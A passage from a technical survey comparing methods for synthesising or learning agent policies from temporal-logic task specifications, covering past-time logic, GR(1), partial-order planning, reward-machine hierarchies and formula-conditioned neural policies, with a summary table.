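| ordering | ¬c U a | O a ∧ H(c → O a) |
| sequence | F(a ∧ XF b) | O(b ∧ YO a) |

Every specification that Shah and colleagues' learner can return is a conjunction of bans, sub-goals and orderings, so it has a past-time version of about the same length.

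Past temporal logic avoids the second exponential in the translation to a DFA, but some tasks need exponentially longer formulas when written in it. Every DFA for the badge task with n-digit numbers has at least 2^(2^n) states. A past formula with k temporal operators translates into a DFA with at most 2^(k+1) states, so a past formula for this task needs at least 2^n − 1 temporal operators. For n = 20 that is over a million operators, while the LTLf formula has 1,122 symbols.

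### Rules and recurring goals

GR(1), or generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of LTL over infinite traces. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced it for synthesis in 2006. A GR(1) specification lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the agent. Both lists may contain starting conditions, rules that relate one step to the next, and goals of the form G F p. The agent must keep its guarantees as long as the environment meets the assumptions.

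A patrol fits this form well. If a door between two rooms opens again and again, the robot must visit a and b again and again and never touch h:

G F open → (G F a ∧ G F b), together with G ¬h

Each state of the game assigns a truth value to every proposition, so n propositions give at most 2^n states and the program needs no translation. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the number of states. Duret-Lutz and colleagues call GR(1) and LTLf synthesis the field's two main success stories so far.

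The author of the specification must add any other memory by hand. The rule G(request → F serve) needs an extra proposition, "pending", that becomes true at an unserved request and false at a service, along with the goal G F ¬pending. Ten response rules need ten such propositions. For the running example, the author would add propositions to track a, b and c, and would essentially be writing the task automaton. Someone who has learned an automaton already has this information, so GR(1) suits automata with few states better than it suits arbitrary formulas.

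A GR(1) strategy can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. If the robot can do this by blocking the door, it doesn't have to patrol, though whoever wrote the specification presumably wanted it to. Restricting the assumptions to things the agent can't influence avoids the problem.

### Planning on the order itself

A planner can work directly with a partial order. If the robot can move freely and sub-goals stay done, the planner can repeatedly choose any sub-goal whose predecessors are finished, without listing the possible sets of completed sub-goals.

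The approach is especially useful for teams. Two robots on a 100 × 100 grid have 100 million joint positions, and the product with the six-state automaton has 600 million states. A planner that uses the order has only to assign a, b and c to robots and decide when each robot should wait. Suppose robot 1 can reach a in two steps and then c in three more, while robot 2 can reach b in four. Robot 1 takes a and c, robot 2 takes b, and the team finishes in five steps. The robots have to communicate only once, because robot 2 must signal that b is done before robot 1 enters c.

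Liu, Guo, Bao and Li applied this idea to LTL tasks in 2023. Their method finds partial orders for the separate parts of a specification and combines them as needed, instead of translating the whole formula and forming a product with all the robots. It finds a first valid plan in polynomial time and can use any remaining time to improve it. They reported plans for formulas of length over 400 and teams of more than 400 robots, while most earlier methods failed at a length of about 25.

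The method's speed depends on the tasks. Their formulas describe jobs that a fleet can divide up, and the method assumes that robots can carry out the jobs they receive. A first plan may take much longer than the best one, and finding the fastest assignment is NP-hard even for two identical robots and jobs with no required order. Tasks with alternatives, such as the iron and rope bridges of Varricchione and colleagues, need several partial orders. The method also assumes that completed sub-goals stay completed, which fails if an opponent can undo them.

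### Machines that call other machines

Some automata are large because they contain the same part many times. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2023), Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues let one reward machine call another, which runs until it finishes and then returns control.

Suppose machine 0 requires a and then b, and each later machine calls the previous one twice. Ten such machines have three states each, 30 in total. The last one requires 1,024 visits in order, so an ordinary reward machine for the same task needs 1,025 states. While the last of the ten machines runs, the agent has to remember its position in each active machine.

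An agent can learn a separate policy for each call and reuse it wherever the call occurs. In the experiments, agents learned faster with a handwritten hierarchy than with an equivalent single machine. The researchers also learned hierarchies from the agent's own runs, starting with easy tasks, and succeeded in some cases where learning the single machine was infeasible.

Calls help with repetition but do little for unordered tasks, because a machine that can make ten calls in any order still has to record which have finished. Separate policies can also make the overall result worse, as they can in HRM.

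### Policies that take the task as input

All of these methods plan for one specification at a time. A neural network can instead take the specification as an input, so one trained policy can attempt many tasks, including some it was not trained on.

LTL2Action (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the policy the formula that remains to be satisfied. After each step, a program rewrites the formula, so F(a ∧ F b) becomes F b once the agent has reached a. The policy therefore needs no other memory of the task, and the program never builds an automaton. A graph neural network processes the formula's syntax tree. The agent receives a reward when the formula becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false.

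The agents trained on random formulas from sets of up to about 10^39 tasks, so most of the tasks they faced were new to them. Vaezipoor and colleagues also tested them on formulas with longer sequences and more parts than in training. Much of the agents' skill carried over, although testing on sampled tasks can't identify which other formulas they would fail on. The reward scheme also limits the method to tasks that a finite run can settle, which excludes patrolling forever because no finite run makes that formula true.

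DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate (2024), also covers patrols, but it goes back to translating the formula into an automaton, in this case a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It looks for paths to a cycle that satisfies the task and turns each path into a sequence of instructions of the form "reach this, avoid that". The agent trains on such sequences. At test time, it estimates how likely it is to complete each one and follows the best. DeepLTL succeeded more often and more quickly than earlier methods on unseen finite and infinite tasks. However, the translation takes computation, and the number of paths can also be a problem, since ten sub-goals with no required order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

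Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2024) avoid building the product by giving the policy a list of DFAs that must all accept. Ten response rules become ten two-state automata, with 20 states in total instead of the product's 1,024. A graph neural network turns the list into a vector, called an embedding, for the policy to use. They first trained this network on automata made from reach-and-avoid steps, and the resulting policies could handle several other kinds of task without further training. In 2025 they proved that suitable embeddings preserve the information needed for an optimal policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy, or that the policy will succeed on a given run.

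The main difference from synthesis is that a learned policy has only a measured success rate, whereas a synthesised strategy works against every behaviour that the model of the environment allows. If no such strategy exists, the synthesis algorithm reports this. A learned policy's success rate can also fall quickly as the number of sub-goals grows. A policy that completes each sub-goal with an independent probability of 95% completes a sequence of twenty only 36% of the time.

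A designer can recover part of the guarantee by treating the safety constraint separately. The automaton for "never h" has two states, so a program with an accurate model of the robot's movements can find and block every action that might lead to h. The network then chooses among the remaining actions. This technique, called shielding, keeps the robot away from h but doesn't ensure that it ever reaches c.

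### The methods compared

In the table, "exact" means that, given enough time and memory, the method either finds a strategy that always works or shows that none exists.

| Method | Worst-case size | Guarantee | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA stored as Boolean formulas | doubly exponential number of states | exact | all of LTLf |
| compositional construction | doubly exponential final DFA, with possibly larger intermediate ones | exact | all of LTLf, with most gain on conjunctions |
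| on-the-fly search | doubly exponential if the search visits every state | exact | all of LTLf, with most gain when a few moves decide the game |
| pure-past logic | singly exponential DFA, linear symbolic form | exact | the same tasks as LTLf, but some formulas are far longer |
| GR(1) | exponential in the number of propositions | exact, if the assumptions hold | step-by-step rules and recurring goals |
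| planning on the partial order | polynomial for a first plan, exponential for the fastest | valid plan if the world behaves as modelled | sub-goals that stay done, with few alternatives |
| hierarchy of reward machines | small machines, but an equivalent single machine can be exponentially larger | depends on the learned policies | tasks with repeated parts |
| policy that reads a formula or a list of DFAs | size of the current formula or list | measured success rate only | tasks similar to those in training |
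| policy that reads paths through an automaton | doubly exponential automaton, and possibly more paths | measured success rate only | LTL tasks, including endless ones |
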